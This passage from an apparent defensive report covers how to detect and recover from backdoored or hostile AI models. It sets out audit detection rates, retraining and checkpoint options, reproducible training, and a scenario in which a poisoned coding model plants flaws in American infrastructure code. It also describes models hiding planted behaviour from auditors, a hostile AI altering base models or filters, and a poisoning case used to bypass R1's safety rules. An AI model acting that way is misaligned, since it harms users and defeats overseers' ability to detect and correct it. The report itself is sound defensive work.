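| Hidden goal, AI agents | Chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internals | 13%, or 42% with many runs combined |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | That each model had a planted behavior | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Shenoy and colleagues | The same, plus an add-on trained on the base model | 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison |
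| Lamerton and Roger, fixed set of tests | What activated the loyalty, but not which politician it served | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger, fixed set of tests | Which politician it served | At most 17% |
| Deliberately poor performance | Neither the training method nor the original model | Ten methods, none reliable |

Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. If half of suspect models were hostile, and an audit caught 58% of the hostile ones and raised no false alarms, about 30% of the models that passed would still be hostile. As with scanners, the figure would be higher if the attacker had tested the model against the same tools. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the best tools lost most of their benefit on models that had learned their behavior from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing.

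The add-on would be less useful for recovery if a hostile AI had altered the base model. Shenoy and colleagues trained it on versions of a base model with known behaviors. It reported two new behaviors in 22% and 26% of answers when later training had introduced them, but in only 8% to 10% when the base model already had them. The method in *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) raised the rate at which models reported their behavior by 4.7 percentage points, but it also compares a model with its base. If the base had been altered, defenders would have no clean model for that comparison.

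Checking the training data can work better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the training conversations, and it identified poisoned conversations that their other audits missed. Its detection became less precise as they mixed in more harmless text.

### Four ways to recover

Defenders can return to an old model, train a new one on old data, train a new one on recent data that they have filtered, or do without. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (word pieces) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this is

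6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

A chip that averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours, so 10,000 chips would take 18 days. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, this would cost about $11 million. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens would cost only about $35,000.

| Option | Cost | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Use a checkpoint from before the last clean date | Storage, and the loss of newer abilities | Older backdoors, unintended goals and whether the date is right |
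| Retrain on archived data | About $11 million in the example, plus trustworthy chips | Poison planted before the archive, and tampering with the training process |
| Retrain on filtered recent data | The same, plus filtering and the loss of some harmless text | Poison that the filter misses, and whether the filter itself is sound |
| Do without | Slower work by people and ordinary programs | None about the model |

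A checkpoint that predates the hostile AI is the best place to start if someone kept a copy offline, because the AI could not have tampered with it. The same is true of old chips and compilers. Many people download published models, so defenders could also compare copies from unrelated owners to check for tampering. An old checkpoint would be weaker than a current model and wouldn't know about recent software.

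Retraining on archived data lets defenders use newer training methods while excluding everything the AI wrote, but it doesn't exclude data that people have poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safety rules.

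Filtered recent data is the riskiest source, because the AI could have written poisoned data specifically to pass the filter. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing filters by planting known bad samples. This would reveal a sabotaged filter, but not one that misses new kinds of poisoned data. Defenders could reduce the risk by adding only small amounts of recent text from sources they have reviewed.

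Defenders can reasonably do without AI models for decisions such as who may log in, which ordinary programs can handle. They also don't need a trustworthy model to write mathematical proofs, since a separate program checks the proofs.

### Reproducible training

Several parties could confirm that a model came from particular data by repeating its training and comparing the weights. Normally the weights won't match, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. For example, if a computer keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. These differences grow over thousands of training steps.

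Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, made training reproducible by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published the data, the training code and a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer, even with a processor or graphics chip from a different maker, and get exactly the same result.

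Defenders could use this method as follows:

1. The parties agree on the data and the training program and record their hashes.
2. They roll dice together to choose the seed, the number from which the program derives all its random choices. This prevents one party from planting a backdoor through the random numbers.
3. One party trains the model and publishes a hash of the weights after every step.
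4. The others divide up the steps, replay them on unrelated hardware and compare the hashes.
5. If everything matches, each party signs the hash of the final weights.

Auditors would need to cover all of the roughly 85,000 steps in the OPEN-1B run. If an attacker had altered ten steps and auditors replayed a random tenth of the run, the auditors would have a 35% chance of missing all ten.

Training this way cost about five times as much as ordinary training, which would raise the $11 million in the earlier example to $55 million. The library that makes the calculations reproducible is proprietary, so defenders would have to examine it or write their own.

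Methods that need less computation provide weaker proof. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes using a program to record and sign every training step, then replaying a random sample of the steps. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by a factor of at most 1.19. However, the practical version assumes that an attacker who controls the training computer cannot forge the recording program's output, which is a risky assumption if the attacker is a capable AI.

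*ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Its tests reproduced all 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and added roughly 9% to 13% to the training time. Defenders could start from an old checkpoint, fine-tune it on a small set of recent text that people have read, and have others replay the fine-tuning. This would cost far less than training a new model.

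As with reproducible software builds, a match shows only where the result came from. If the agreed data contained 250 poisoned documents, every party would reproduce the same backdoor.

### Nine months of suspect code

A hostile model can also leave flaws in everything it has written. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that by late 2028, AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. In their scenario, Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company and learn how it filters training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned data that will get through the filter.

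In the scenario, the company's next coding model adds flaws only when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. The flaws look like ordinary mistakes and are few enough that the total seems normal. Researchers at the company discover the backdoor nine months later, after attackers have used the flaws to enter banks, military systems and power networks. Nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, and the country has to rewrite years of infrastructure.

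Developers may not need to rewrite everything if they have kept their version history, a dated record of every change. They could return to the last version from before the model's release and review the later changes one at a time. If a bank has 20 million lines of code and a tenth of them changed in those nine months, reading the changes at 200 lines an hour would take 10,000 hours, or five person-years. Reviewers would still miss some flaws, especially those that depend on the exact timing of two events.

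Developers should restore the security fixes from those nine months first, rewriting them by hand or with a model unconnected to the suspect one. They can discard features that few people use. For the most sensitive code, such as login checks, they could require a proof of the properties that matter. Tests that the suspect model wrote are poor evidence, because it could have left out the cases that would expose flaws in its code.

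Investigators could narrow the search if they discovered the backdoor's trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. The models' internal values separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. If the AI company had saved its users' prompts, it could run them through the compromised model again on an isolated computer and list the projects where the backdoor was probably active. The company should keep that model as evidence for this reason. Projects missing from the list would still need some review, since the model might have a second trigger or the saved prompts might be incomplete.

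Replacing the code would not remove attackers who had already used the flaws to get in, so each organization would also have to rebuild its computers and change its keys. Developers should check compilers and build tools before other programs, because an altered compiler could have added flaws even to programs that people wrote without AI.
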